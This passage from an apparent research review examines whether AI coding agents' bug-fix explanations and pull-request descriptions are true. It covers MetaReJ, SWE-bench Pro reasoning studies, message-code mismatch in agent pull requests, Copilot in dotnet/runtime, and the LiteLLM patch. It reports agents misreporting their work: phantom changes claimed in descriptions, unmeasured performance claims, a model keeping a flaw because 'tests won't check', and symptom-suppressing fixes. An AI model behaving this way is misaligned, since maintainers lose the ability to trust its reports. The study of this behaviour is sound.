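The paper illustrates this on JacksonCore-8 with one variant of each kind. ThinkRepair rejected its own explanation of the nested version and accepted its explanation of the altered one, so it scored 1. ReInFix answered both as expected and scored 0.

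The score measures consistency, so it can miss a wrong diagnosis that a model applies consistently. In Lang-12, a Java method for generating random strings failed to check for a missing or empty character array. ThinkRepair's diagnosis was instead that an `&&` should be `||`. It gave the same diagnosis for a preserved variant and confirmed that this diagnosis applied to the original. For an altered variant, which lacked the condition, it gave a different explanation and correctly denied that this explanation applied to the original. These answers were consistent, so MetaReJ passed the false explanation.

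### How good the detector is

Averaged over the three systems, 92 per cent of the explanations MetaReJ flags are incorrect (a precision of 0.92), and it flags 64 per cent of the incorrect ones (a recall of 0.64). The precision is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the explanations were incorrect to begin with, and a detector that flagged everything would have an average precision of 0.72.

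The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) accounts for this. Let TP be the number of incorrect explanations that the detector flags and FN the number it misses. Let FP be the number of correct explanations it flags and TN the number it leaves alone. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for one that flags at random, whatever share of the explanations is incorrect. For ReInFix, MetaReJ flagged half of the 406 incorrect explanations and did not flag 91 per cent of the 305 correct ones. That makes 203 true positives, 203 false negatives, about 278 true negatives and about 27 false positives, which gives an MCC of about 0.44. The published value is 0.43, and the average for the three systems is 0.39.

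In the table, the last column follows from the published recall and the share of correct explanations that MetaReJ left alone.

| System | Explanations | Share incorrect | Precision | Recall | MCC | Share incorrect among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 431 | 87.5% | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.34 | about 72% |
| MORepair | 614 | 70.7% | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.39 | about 50% |
| ReInFix | 711 | 57.1% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.43 | about 42% |

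MetaReJ's highest precision, on ThinkRepair, is therefore its least impressive result. When MetaReJ does not flag a ThinkRepair explanation, that explanation is still more likely to be wrong than right. The precision reported for MORepair looks too high, since the other published figures imply about 0.86.

The earlier detectors did much worse. DrHall flagged almost every ThinkRepair explanation, which gave it a precision of 0.87 and an MCC of −0.06. The paper's headline improvement of 333 per cent compares MetaReJ's 0.39 on MORepair with 0.09 for the best alternative. The MCC fell for all three systems when Claude Opus 4.5 replaced the original model as judge of whether the new explanations applied. Nguyen Tung and colleagues attribute this kind of loss to the uncertainty that an outside judge introduces. They describe false alarms as rare, but depending on the system, MetaReJ flagged 9 to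 28 per cent of the correct explanations, so a maintainer who discarded every flagged repair would lose some good ones.

### A sound explanation with a suppressing patch

The case for such a detector is based on the idea that an incorrect explanation signals an unreliable patch. JacksonCore-8 fits this idea in both directions, but Nguyen Tung and colleagues do not report how often the explanation and patch were both right, both wrong, or only one was right. Without those counts, readers can't tell how many suppressing patches came with a sound diagnosis, or how much a maintainer could infer about a patch from its explanation.

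MetaReJ may well miss a suppressing patch that comes with a sound explanation, because it never checks whether the patch does what the explanation describes. The patch appears only as background when the model explains the variants. Suppose again that an agent correctly identifies the unit mismatch in the token example but writes a patch that catches the exception. Given a rewritten verifier, it would probably identify the mismatch again and answer that this explanation applies to the original. Given a variant with a different bug, it would give a different explanation and answer that this one does not apply to the original, so the score would be 0. The annotators might also have passed the explanation, since the diagnosis is right. MetaReJ could still catch such a case if the exception handler happened to make the model's answers inconsistent.

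### Wrong beliefs behind wrong patches

When a wrong patch comes with a false explanation, the false belief may not have caused the patch. Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for that causal link in coding agents' reasoning. They ran four open-weight models, two from DeepSeek and two from Qwen, on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of larger repository tasks covering both bug fixes and new features. They chose open-weight models because commercial developers usually hide their models' full reasoning.

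A language model extracted 76,537 checkable claims from the 400 runs, about 191 per run. An agent checked each one against the task description, the original repository and library documentation, without seeing the patch or the test results. It refuted 11.2 per cent of the claims. The researchers reviewed 896 of these refutations by hand and confirmed 86.3 per cent, which lowers the estimated share of faulty claims to 9.6 per cent. They did not look for faulty claims the agent missed, so the true share is probably higher.

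The models were right about their instructions more often than about the code. The checking agent refuted 5.5 per cent of claims about what the task required, 13.5 per cent of claims about how the existing code behaved, and 14.7 per cent of claims that some mechanism would achieve the required result. The last kind is closest to a root-cause claim. In one run, a DeepSeek model had to write code to detect when Teleport, an access-control system, could not reach a database server. It searched the error message for "connection refused" and concluded that this was sufficient. The driver's timeout errors are worded differently, so the patch missed them.

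Most of the confirmed faulty claims concerned real functions and files but misstated what the code did or how far a statement applied. Only 11.3 per cent referred to a wrong or non-existent object, so looking up the names would expose few of the faulty claims.

Faulty claims are too common to predict failure by themselves. They occurred in 96.7 per cent of the runs that solved their task. These runs often succeeded anyway because the agent later corrected itself or the patch did not depend on the claim. The researchers therefore started with the 188 failed runs and wrote an edit for each that made the patch pass. They then read the full reasoning text for false claims that could account for the defects. They found 182 such claims, with at least one in 127 of the runs (67.6 per cent). In the sample they checked by hand, only about one faulty claim in 26 was linked to a defect in this way.

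To test the links, they replayed each run to the point just before submission, corrected one claim in a message, and let the agent revise its patch. In 162 of 182 replays (89.0 per cent), the agent fixed the defect linked to that claim, typically by changing about 13 lines. For example, a DeepSeek model working on Ansible, an automation tool, wrongly assumed that it always had to check whether a firewall chain existed after failing to find a rule in it. Only user-defined chains need this check, since built-in ones always exist. After the correction, the agent skipped the check for built-in chains and solved the task.

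Few of the other corrections had such a clear effect on the tests. Only 34 of the 182 revised patches passed more tests than before, and 21 solved their task. Correcting all the linked claims in a run at once solved 22 of the 188 failed runs. Many patches had further defects, and the tests did not cover some of the repaired behaviour. In the forum software NodeBB, a model had to reserve certain tags for privileged users and guessed that the comparison should be case-sensitive. The program converts tags to lower case before storing them, so anyone could create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`, and no test checked for this.

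The 89.0 per cent is weaker evidence of causation than it looks, because correcting a belief also reveals what is wrong with the patch. An agent might use that information to fix the defect even if the belief had not caused it. As a control, the researchers could have pointed out the defect without mentioning the belief, or just asked the agent to review its patch. The same people also identified the claim behind each defect and judged whether the defect was gone. Still, the researchers found these claims in the agents' own reasoning, and many of the patches do what one would expect from the claims. Together with the replays, this is good evidence that agents often write wrong patches because they believe something false.

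This supports misdiagnosis as a common origin of false explanations, with two qualifications. First, only 2 of the 182 linked claims were diagnoses in the strict sense, meaning claims about where the existing program fell short of the task. The others concerned the behaviour of existing code (69), the requirements (61) or the adequacy of the fix (50). Second, the study examined reasoning text and did not check whether the false beliefs reappeared in the agents' final messages. Many probably did, since an agent that believes its string check is sufficient has no reason to report otherwise.

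The coding agents usually had access to evidence that their claims were wrong. The checking agent refuted 150 of the 182 linked claims, and the coding agents could read the task description and the repository too.

The study leaves out claims about the agent's own edits, so it can't count how often agents misdescribe their patches, but some of the 61 failed runs without a linked claim show how this could happen. In Open Library, an online book catalogue, a DeepSeek model correctly listed a function among those it had to move to a new module, then deleted it from the old module without adding it to the new one. If its final message had reported the move as complete, the error would have been in its description of the patch, not in its reasoning about the original code. In one published excerpt, a model may have knowingly taken a shortcut, keeping a flawed assignment in a patch because "tests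 won't check".

### Whether better understanding yields better fixes

If false beliefs cause wrong patches, models that understand a bug better should repair it more often. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 832 Java bugs from Defects4J with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study used tasks to measure how well each model understood a bug, rather than grading written explanations. Along with producing a patch, the model had to pick out the tests that expose the bug, predict which lines those tests execute, or write a new test that fails on the buggy program and passes on the developer's version.

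The models showed a better understanding of bugs when their patches passed the developers' tests. GPT-5's average score for identifying the tests that exposed the bug was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 when its patches passed, and 0.21 when they failed. The other two models showed similar gaps. But some bugs are easier both to understand and to fix, which could produce the same pattern even if understanding a bug doesn't help a model fix it. Cai and colleagues therefore claim only a correlation.

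There were many exceptions. Depending on the model, between 46 and 68 per cent of the new tests that accompanied a passing patch were invalid, and between 26 and 43 per cent of those that accompanied a failing patch were valid. In nine of the cases the researchers inspected, the model's new test passed on the model's patch but failed on the developer's. The patch and the test contained the same misunderstanding, so running the test would not have shown a maintainer that the patch was wrong.

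Pass rates were much higher when the prompt also asked for a prediction of which lines would be executed. GPT-5 passed the developers' tests on 55.9 per cent of the bugs with this prompt and 26.3 per cent with the baseline prompt, which asked only for a patch. This doesn't show that reasoning about execution improves repairs, because the baseline prompt contained only the faulty functions, while the prediction prompt also included the failing tests.

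A comparison within one of the tasks isolates the value of this information a little better. Some bugs had so many relevant tests that the researchers split them over several prompts, and for 404 bugs, some prompts included a test that exposed the bug and others did not. GPT-5 repaired 59 of these bugs only when the prompt included such a test and 36 only when it did not. Claude repaired 17 only with such a test and 50 only without one. A bug counted as repaired in either group of prompts if any prompt in that group produced a passing patch, so a group with more prompts had more chances. Even so, showing Claude a test that exposed the bug did not reliably lead to a repair.

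The researchers also read 812 patches and found what they call a repair hallucination in 590, or 72.7 per cent. They use the term for any patch that does not compile, fails the tests, or passes them but departs from the intended repair. The most common type, at 45.9 per cent of the 590, was a change to code that did not cause the bug. The models made this error even though the prompt contained only functions that the developers had changed in their own fix, which already narrowed down the bug's location. A wrong repair strategy at the right location accounted for another 18.5 per cent.

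About 16 per cent of the 590 patches passed every test. One was for JFreeChart, where copying an empty time series caused an error because the copying routine received −1 as the index of the last item. Claude added a special case for empty series and left the rest of the method unchanged. The developers changed the method to copy the whole object and its data. Claude's patch removed the reported error, but the method still did not copy a series in the intended way.

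### Executable explanations

All these checks rely on a person or a language model to judge prose. *AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) instead has agents state the cause of a bug as conditions a computer can evaluate. The paper cites a case in which Microsoft's Copilot agent proposed a fix for .NET, and the lead developer asked, "what causes us to get into this situation in the first place?"

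An explanation in the system has three parts. The input condition describes the inputs that trigger the bug, and the output condition describes the symptom. The infection condition is an expression about the program's internal state at a particular line, and the expression is true only when the bug is active. One agent turns the bug report into input and output conditions, a second finds the relevant code, and a third writes the infection conditions.

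The input and output conditions together form a property-based test, which generates many inputs of a given kind and checks the same property for each. The test is used in place of a proof of {I} P {O}, which means that if the input condition I holds before program P runs, and P finishes, the output condition O holds afterwards. AutoCodeSherpa runs the test on the buggy program to check that every generated input leads to the symptom. An input condition that is too broad would include harmless inputs and fail this check.

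The paper's example is from SymPy, where a user could not get a numerical value for one custom function applied to another. The bug report gave a few concrete expressions, which the agents generalised to the condition that a function's argument is itself a function. They evaluated this condition at two lines. At the first, the program fails to handle such an argument and raises an exception. At the second, an exception handler returns nothing. The developers repaired the first line, so the bad state no longer reaches the second.

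The diagnosis in the token example could be written in the same form. The test below is invented and follows the style of Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing.

```python
# Input condition: a token that has not yet expired
@given(id=text(), at=integers(1000, 10**9),
       lifetime=integers(1, 10**5), elapsed=integers(0, 10**5))
def test_unexpired_token(id, at, lifetime, elapsed):
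    assume(elapsed < lifetime)
    token = issue(id, at=at, lifetime=lifetime)
    # Output condition on the buggy program: TokenExpired
    assert verify(token, now_ms=(at + elapsed) * 1000)

# Infection condition, evaluated at the line that raises TokenExpired:
#     now_ms / 1000 <= token.expires_at
```

In the original program, every generated token triggers the exception. The infection condition is true each time because the program rejects a token that is still valid. Checking the same conditions on the five patches gives these results.

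| Patch | Property-based test | Valid token reaches the `raise` line |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the units | pass | no |
| Catch the exception | pass | yes |
| Delete the assertion | fail | yes |
| Special-case `t1` | fail | yes |
| Remove the check | pass | no |

The property-based test exposes the special case because it generates tokens with other names. It can't expose the caught exception because the verifier now accepts every token. Checking the infection condition does expose it, because valid tokens still reach the `raise` line. MetaReJ lacks this comparison between diagnosis and patch. A patch that removes the expiry check passes both checks, because the explanation covers only valid tokens that the program wrongly rejects. Only the held-out test with an expired token detects that patch.

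Kang and colleagues report that the agents' input conditions were 79 per cent accurate and their infection conditions 78 per cent accurate, so about one in five of each kind was wrong. A wrong condition can lead to a correct patch being rejected or a symptom-suppressing one being accepted. Despite these errors, running the explanations against candidate patches identified correct ones with higher precision than two earlier tools, SpecRover and Otter++. The explanations also helped another repair tool, Agentless, locate faults and write patches.

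## Agent-written fixes in real projects

Maintainers of real projects seldom get an executable explanation of a fix. They get a pull request with a title and a prose description, and decide from these and the diff whether to merge it. Three studies from 2026 examined how closely agents' descriptions match their code changes. A close match doesn't show that the description is true, because a description can match the diff perfectly and still be wrong about the bug.

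### Mismatches between description and diff

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 closed pull requests by five coding agents. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub, and the researchers kept only projects with more than 100 stars and a permissive licence. For each pull request, they computed a similarity score,

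s = 0.3 s_s + 0.4 s_f + 0.3 s_t.

The first signal, s_s, rates whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The second, s_f, rates whether the pull request changes the kinds of file its description mentions, such as tests or documentation. The third, s_t, rates whether the wording fits the pull request's task label, such as "bug fix". s_f has the largest weight because file types offer the most concrete evidence. A pull request that scores below 0.61 counts as a mismatch.

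The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7 per cent of the total. It flagged 113 of the 5,319 bug fixes, or 2.1 per cent. Maintainers accepted a far smaller share of the flagged pull requests than of the others.

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Accepted if flagged | Accepted if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
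| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% (1 of 2) | 69.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Copilot accounts for much of the overall gap in acceptance between flagged pull requests and the rest. It wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and maintainers merged only 8 of those 234. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates would be about 62 per cent for flagged pull requests and 82 per cent for the rest. Gong and colleagues still found lower acceptance for flagged pull requests after controlling for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. Their data can't show whether maintainers rejected the pull requests because of the descriptions.

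Two annotators also classified 432 pull requests that they had judged partly or wholly misaligned. In 45.4 per cent, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, which the paper calls phantom changes. Descriptions left out significant changes in another 22.0 per cent and had placeholder or incomplete text in 18.8 per cent. Five rarer types made up the rest. Among bug fixes, phantom changes accounted for 53.5 per cent.

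Many phantom changes were probably abandoned drafts rather than false claims of repair. They made up 74.0 per cent of Copilot's mismatches. Microsoft, which reviewed ten months of Copilot's pull requests in dotnet/runtime, the repository for the .NET runtime and its core libraries, explains that the agent now starts each one with an empty commit. Copilot never changed a line in 59 of the 878 pull requests, and maintainers merged none of those 59. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]", for work in progress. A description of work that an agent never started is misleading, but a maintainer can see at once that there is nothing to merge.

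The score also misses many real mismatches. On 600 pull requests that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, its precision was 0.742 and its recall 0.548. These figures imply that it missed 19 of the 42 misaligned pull requests in the sample and wrongly flagged 8 others. If it did equally well on the whole dataset, about 550 pull requests would be misaligned, or 2.4 per cent. The true share could be higher, because flagged pull requests were about three times as common in the sample as in the dataset, which left the unflagged ones, where the misses are, underrepresented. The researchers also chose the threshold using labelled validation data, which tends to make a detector look a little better than it is.

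### A false claim with a perfect score

A symptom-suppressing fix with a false root-cause claim can get full marks under the formula. Suppose an agent in the token example catches the exception, adds a test to check that the verifier accepts a second valid token, and opens a pull request labelled as a bug fix. The description reads, "Fix unit mismatch in token expiry. The verifier compared milliseconds with seconds, so it rejected valid tokens. Adds a regression test."

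Three short sentences suit a change of about a dozen lines, so s_s can be 1. The description mentions a test and the diff contains one, so s_f can be 1. The word "fix" matches the label, so s_t can also be 1. The table compares this pull request with a real repair and an honest stopgap, scoring each signal 0 or 1 for simplicity.

| Change | Description | s_s | s_f | s_t | s | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
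| Units converted, test added | "Fix unit mismatch in token expiry..." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | no |
| Exception caught, test added | "Fix unit mismatch in token expiry..." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | no |
| Exception caught, no test | "Stopgap fix: accepts expired tokens. Unit mismatch remains. Tests to follow." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | yes |

The first two pull requests get the same score because the formula doesn't depend on what the code does. The third loses its marks for file types if the software counts "tests to follow" as a mention of tests. It would then fall just below the threshold, even though its description is the only one in the table that accurately describes a suppressing patch. A zero for length or wording still leaves a passing score of 0.7 if the other two signals are perfect.

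A human annotator who read the diff might notice that the agent had not converted any units, but might well still label the pull request "partially aligned" because the file, the test and the diagnosis are right. The 1.7 per cent figure was calculated by counting partially aligned pull requests as aligned.

Even a perfect measure of mismatch between descriptions and code changes would miss a misdiagnosis. If the agent wrongly blames drifting clocks and writes, "Servers' clocks disagree, so `verify` now ignores `TokenExpired`", the description matches the change exactly but is false about the cause. The true rate of false root-cause claims could therefore be higher or lower than 1.7 per cent. That figure includes drafts and incomplete descriptions that may make no such claim, and it excludes false claims in descriptions with suitable length, file types and wording.

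### Why textual similarity can't test a cause

Two other studies of AIDev compared agents' descriptions with those written by humans. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared descriptions with diffs for 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by humans. One of their measures, TF–IDF, weights each word by how often it occurs in a text and how rare it is in others. The weighted counts for the description and the diff form two vectors, v_d and v_c, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

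cos(v_d, v_c) = (v_d · v_c) / (‖v_d‖ ‖v_c‖).

The cosine is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same weighted proportions. For their semantic measures, Ogenrwot and Businge used CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two models trained on code, to turn each text into a vector meant to represent its meaning, then computed the cosine in the same way.

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, sampled 647 pull requests by agents and 571 by humans. They compared each pull request's description with its commit messages. They also had a model write a commit message from each diff and compared it with the actual one. Finally, they had GPT-4o rate the commit messages out of ten. The table gives the typical scores from both studies.

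| Texts compared | Measure | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and diff | TF–IDF | 0.094 | 0.068 |
| Description and diff | CodeBERT | 0.938 | 0.935 |
| Description and diff | GraphCodeBERT | 0.830 | 0.807 |
| Description and commit messages | Embedding similarity | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Commit message and one generated from the diff | Embedding similarity | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Commit message alone | GPT-4o rating | 4/10 | 2/10 |

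On these measures, agents describe individual changes at least as closely as humans do, but humans summarise several commits slightly better. Most of the differences are small.

The high semantic scores are weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear. The lowest CodeBERT score among all the agents' pull requests was 0.72, so the measure may give a high score to almost any description of code. Scoring each description against the diff from an unrelated pull request would have helped test this, but Ogenrwot and Businge report no such comparison. When Gong and colleagues used a different embedding model to detect mismatches, it flagged 60.0 per cent of their dataset. Its precision on the labelled sample was 0.083, which is hardly better than flagging pull requests at random, since about 7 per cent of that sample was misaligned.

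Ogenrwot and Businge removed more of the evidence when they prepared the diffs, by stripping the plus and minus signs that mark added and deleted lines. A patch that deletes the token verifier's expiry check therefore becomes the same text as one that restores it, and any description gets the same score for both. The description "fixed the unit mismatch in token expiry" shares at most the word "token" with either the unit conversion or the exception handler.

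Better text processing would restore the signs but not solve the basic problem. "The unit mismatch caused the rejection, and this change removes it" is a claim about how the program behaves on every input the fault affects, including untested ones. Its truth may depend on code outside the diff. In the mruby case, the agent's diff only added a check in the virtual machine, while the fault was in the compiler. A description based on the crash report might even be closer to that diff than to the correct repair, because the description and the diff would both concern the virtual machine.

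Comparing descriptions with commit messages is an even weaker test of truth, because the same agent usually writes both. If the agent writes "fix unit mismatch" in both, they match whatever the code does. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their scores may not fully capture factual correctness. The agent pull requests in their data date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the results describe early versions of the agents.

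### Copilot in dotnet/runtime

Unlike the similarity scores, case reports draw on someone's examination of the bug. To document a false root-cause claim, a report must record the symptom, the change, the wording of the claim, and evidence that the fault remained. The dotnet/runtime cases include some of these, but they don't establish that a root-cause claim was false.

Kang and colleagues quote a maintainer who asked, about one of Copilot's 2025 pull requests in this repository, how the program got into the failing state. That is the right question to ask about a guard, but the question alone doesn't show that the patch suppressed a symptom or that Copilot had claimed to fix the cause.

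Microsoft's review covers May 2025 to March 2026. The maintainers began using Copilot's coding agent on the day of its public launch, without giving it instructions for building the repository, and a firewall blocked packages that the build needed. Copilot therefore couldn't compile or test the fixes it proposed. Any claim it made then to have fixed a bug had no test results to support it, even when the patch was right.

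Among pull requests with a decision, 38.1 per cent of those opened before the first changes to this set-up were merged, compared with 69 per cent afterwards. Microsoft attributes the improvement to better preparation rather than better models. The later pull requests also benefited from newer models and more experience in choosing tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of letting the agent run the code.

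Over the whole period, maintainers merged 535 of Copilot's 878 pull requests, closed 253 and left 90 open. They merged 67.9 per cent of those they decided on, compared with 87.1 per cent for Microsoft's human developers, who tended to take on harder work. For Copilot's bug fixes, the rate was 69.4 per cent. Microsoft warns that vague bug reports produce pull requests that "might fix a symptom but miss the root cause", but doesn't count such pull requests.

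The review's best-documented incomplete fix is Copilot's patch for a bug in the Base64 decoder. The decoder, which turns encoded text back into binary data, wrongly reported that a small output buffer was too short when the input contained whitespace. A .NET developer reported the bug with a reproduction and pointed to the method that mishandled whitespace. Copilot added a missing `if` block for the reported case, along with tests, and the maintainers merged the patch after asking for more tests. The same developer later found other variations of the problem, reopened the issue and wrote another pull request, which left Copilot's change unaltered.

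Copilot's `if` block belonged in the code and correctly fixed part of the problem, so it wasn't a guard hiding a fault. Copilot could truthfully have said that the patch "handles whitespace in the reported case", but not that it "fixes whitespace handling for small buffers". Microsoft doesn't quote Copilot's description, so the case documents only an incomplete fix. It still shows why agents can easily overstate a repair. Microsoft observes that Copilot doesn't look beyond the scope of its assignment, but a root-cause claim covers every input that the fault affects, including those missing from the bug report.

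Microsoft warns that Copilot sometimes writes tests that treat existing bugs as expected behaviour, as the agent did with pyflwdir. Such tests make a later, correct fix look like a regression. The risk is considerable because test code made up 65.7 per cent of the lines added in Copilot's merged pull requests.

In another case, someone opened an issue requesting that the regular-expression parser reject some patterns it accepted. Copilot changed the parser and updated the tests to match. When a maintainer read the test changes, he realised that the old behaviour was deliberate and closed both the pull request and the issue. Copilot had changed the oracle, as in the deleted-assertion patch, but it was carrying out an explicit request and the edits were visible in the diff.

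The review also includes a useful disclosure. Copilot warned maintainers in a pull request's description not to merge its experimental change to a data structure. The maintainers agreed that the structure was unsuitable and closed the pull request. However, Copilot has also claimed performance improvements, such as a doubling of speed, without measuring them. Maintainers now require benchmark results for every performance change, whoever wrote it. Root-cause claims are harder to check this way because no standard benchmark covers all the inputs a particular fault affects.

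Microsoft sells Copilot, so it has an interest in these results, and the engineer who wrote the review is one of the agent's two heaviest users in the repository. But the review reports failures openly, and the pull requests are public.

### The LiteLLM patch

In the LiteLLM case, someone attacked the patched software and found it still vulnerable. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that connects an organisation's software to many language models. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026), two of its endpoints let a user test a connection to a tool server before saving the settings. The settings could include a command, which the endpoints ran on the host. The endpoints checked for a valid key but not the user's role, so anyone with a low-privilege key could run arbitrary commands.

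Version 1.83.7 restricted the endpoints to administrators. In June 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that attackers were exploiting the vulnerability. Help Net Security relayed advice to upgrade to the fixed version or, if that wasn't possible, to block the endpoints and take other precautions.

Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, reports that researchers at the security company TrendAI examined the patch for a LiteLLM vulnerability they had reported earlier. They found that they could still exploit the vulnerability, and the version history showed that LiteLLM's developers had used AI to write the patch. The magazine identifies the vulnerability as CVE-2026-42271 but doesn't describe the code change that TrendAI tested, so the patch may or may not have been the new role check in version 1.83.7.

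A role check isn't necessarily a symptom-suppressing patch, since even a correct program has to handle requests from users without administrator rights. The check would be an incomplete repair if an unauthorised user could still run commands by another route. TrendAI's successful attack is much better evidence than the form of the edit.

The case documents an incomplete AI-assisted security fix, but it doesn't show that a model falsely claimed to have repaired the root cause. Elektroniktidningen doesn't quote the commit message or any other text that the AI wrote with the patch. Calling a release "the fixed version" tells users that the problem is gone, but that is a claim about the release, and the maintainers may have written it.

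TrendAI's explanation is that language models often start from common, well-documented fixes for a given type of vulnerability. The resulting patch can block a particular attack without removing the weakness, or it can break the feature it was meant to protect. This explanation is plausible and fits the PatchBench results, but the LiteLLM patch alone can't establish it, because human developers use standard fixes too.

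TrendAI found 4,459 LiteLLM installations reachable from the internet, and 65 per cent ran a version older than the patched one. The rest ran the patched version or a later one, but Elektroniktidningen reports that updating did not fully protect them. Their operators had less reason to take further precautions than those who knew they were running an outdated version.

### Swallowed errors and silent fallbacks

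If a symptom-suppressing patch makes a program catch an exception and continue with a default value, users see no crash or error message to report. The fault may appear much later as a wrong result in a different part of the program.

Team Atlanta's security evaluation, *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, sorts faulty patches by type and lists 38 entries in which the agent patched the symptom instead of the root cause. Some agents reset an invalid pointer at the crash site when they should have initialised it in a shared function. Others enlarged a buffer to stop an overflow but left the off-by-one error that caused it. An agent could also double a memory allocation, after which the program silently read meaningless data. In a separate category, agents added a correct null check but combined it with an early return that skipped the rest of the function's work.

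These examples appear to come from an evaluation, so they don't show how often maintainers receive such patches. They also don't show what the agents claimed about the patches. "Enlarges the buffer to prevent an overflow" would accurately describe a suppressing patch, since it doesn't mention the off-by-one error. "Adds a null check" would also be accurate, but would omit the early return that changes the program's behaviour. Gong and colleagues' annotators might classify the second description as understating the scope of the change.

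Searching merged pull requests for new exception handlers that do nothing would be easy, but it would miscount suppressing patches. Some matches would be legitimate, because a program can be right to ignore a harmless exception. The search would also miss handlers that write to a log or return an empty list but still hide a fault from the code that depends on the result. An accurate count would require someone to work out what each program was supposed to do after the error, then check whether the pull request described the change as a fix.

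### From individual cases to a rate

The Base64 and LiteLLM cases were discovered because people who already knew the original problem went back to it. Most patches probably don't get this second look. The more thoroughly a patch hides its symptom, the less likely anyone is to investigate, so published cases probably under-represent the most effective suppressions. Publicity can also cause failures to be over-represented. People online widely ridiculed Copilot's early failures in dotnet/runtime, which made them far more visible than routine fixes that worked.

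Case reports also often omit the total number of fixes attempted, as with the two Patch the Planet fixes that Mierczuk and colleagues discuss. Microsoft does give the total number of pull requests, but its merge rate measures the share that maintainers accepted, not the share that fully repaired the bug.

Revert rates are a poor measure of how often patches only suppress symptoms. Maintainers later reverted 3 of Copilot's 535 merged pull requests (0.6 per cent) and 33 of the 4,251 others (0.8 per cent), so there is no sign that Copilot's merged changes were unusually harmful. But maintainers have little reason to revert a patch that stops a crash, even if it leaves part of the fault in place. They are more likely to keep it and add another fix, as they did with the Base64 decoder, and a count of reverts would miss that case.

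Measuring how often merged bug fixes make false root-cause claims would require a random sample of those fixes. Researchers would have to record each root-cause claim before they knew whether the patch was correct, reproduce the bug, and test the patch on inputs beyond those in the report. The sample could come from Gong and colleagues' dataset, which contains about 3,800 merged bug fixes. If about 10 per cent of the patches had false root-cause claims, a random sample of 400 would estimate that rate to within roughly 3 percentage points. Most of the work would be reproducing the bugs and establishing what each program was meant to do.

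## How reviewers respond to patches and their explanations

A false root-cause claim does most of its harm when a reviewer believes it. A patch's explanation might help the reviewer notice that the diff plainly doesn't touch the stated cause, or it might just make the patch easier to accept.

An explanation can make reviewers more likely to accept both good and bad patches. Suppose a third of the patches that reach a reviewer only suppress a symptom. Without explanations, the reviewer accepts 80 per cent of the correct patches and 50 per cent of the suppressing ones, so 24 per cent of the accepted patches are suppressing. With explanations, those acceptance rates rise to 90 and 80 per cent. The reviewer now accepts more correct patches, but the share of accepted patches that are suppressing rises to 31 per cent. To show that explanations help, an experiment must therefore include wrong patches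 and report the results for them separately.

### Generated patches without explanations

In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014) asked 95 people to fix five real Java bugs. The participants were 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each bug came with one hint, either the name of the faulty method or one of two machine-generated patches. Both patches passed all the tests, but 85 developers and students in an earlier survey had found one more acceptable than the other.

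| Hint | Fixes submitted | Correct fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the faulty method | 109 | 52 (48%) |
| Better-ranked patch | 116 | 82 (71%) |
| Worse-ranked patch | 112 | 37 (33%) |

After controlling for the bug and the participants' background, Tao and colleagues found that the better patch multiplied the odds of a correct fix by 3.5. The harm from the worse patch is less certain (p = 0.09). It seemed to affect more experienced programmers too, who fixed 60 per cent of bugs correctly with the method's name and 45 per cent with the worse patch.

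For one bug, the fix belonged five lines above the statement that threw the exception. Seventy per cent of the fixes by people who saw the better patch were correct, while nobody who saw the worse patch or only the method's name fixed the bug correctly. For another bug, the worse patch deleted the body of a loop. People who saw it did as well as those who saw only the method's name, possibly because the deletion looked suspicious. Crude suppression may therefore mislead reviewers less than suppression that resembles a real fix.

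Seeing one correct patch among several incorrect ones may not help developers write a fix. Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, told two groups of developers which line of a C program was defective and also gave one group five generated patches, one of them correct. That group produced no more correct fixes than the other and was no faster. These participants were writing fixes, which is a different task from deciding whether to merge one.

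### AutoSD

*Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) presents AutoSD, a repair tool that records its debugging as a series of experiments, and directly tests the explanations it produces. A language model proposes a hypothesis about the bug and predicts what a debugger command or a small code change will show. The tool runs the experiment and returns the actual result, and the model marks the hypothesis as supported, rejected or undecided. After at most three rounds, the model writes a patch, and the record of those rounds serves as the patch's explanation.

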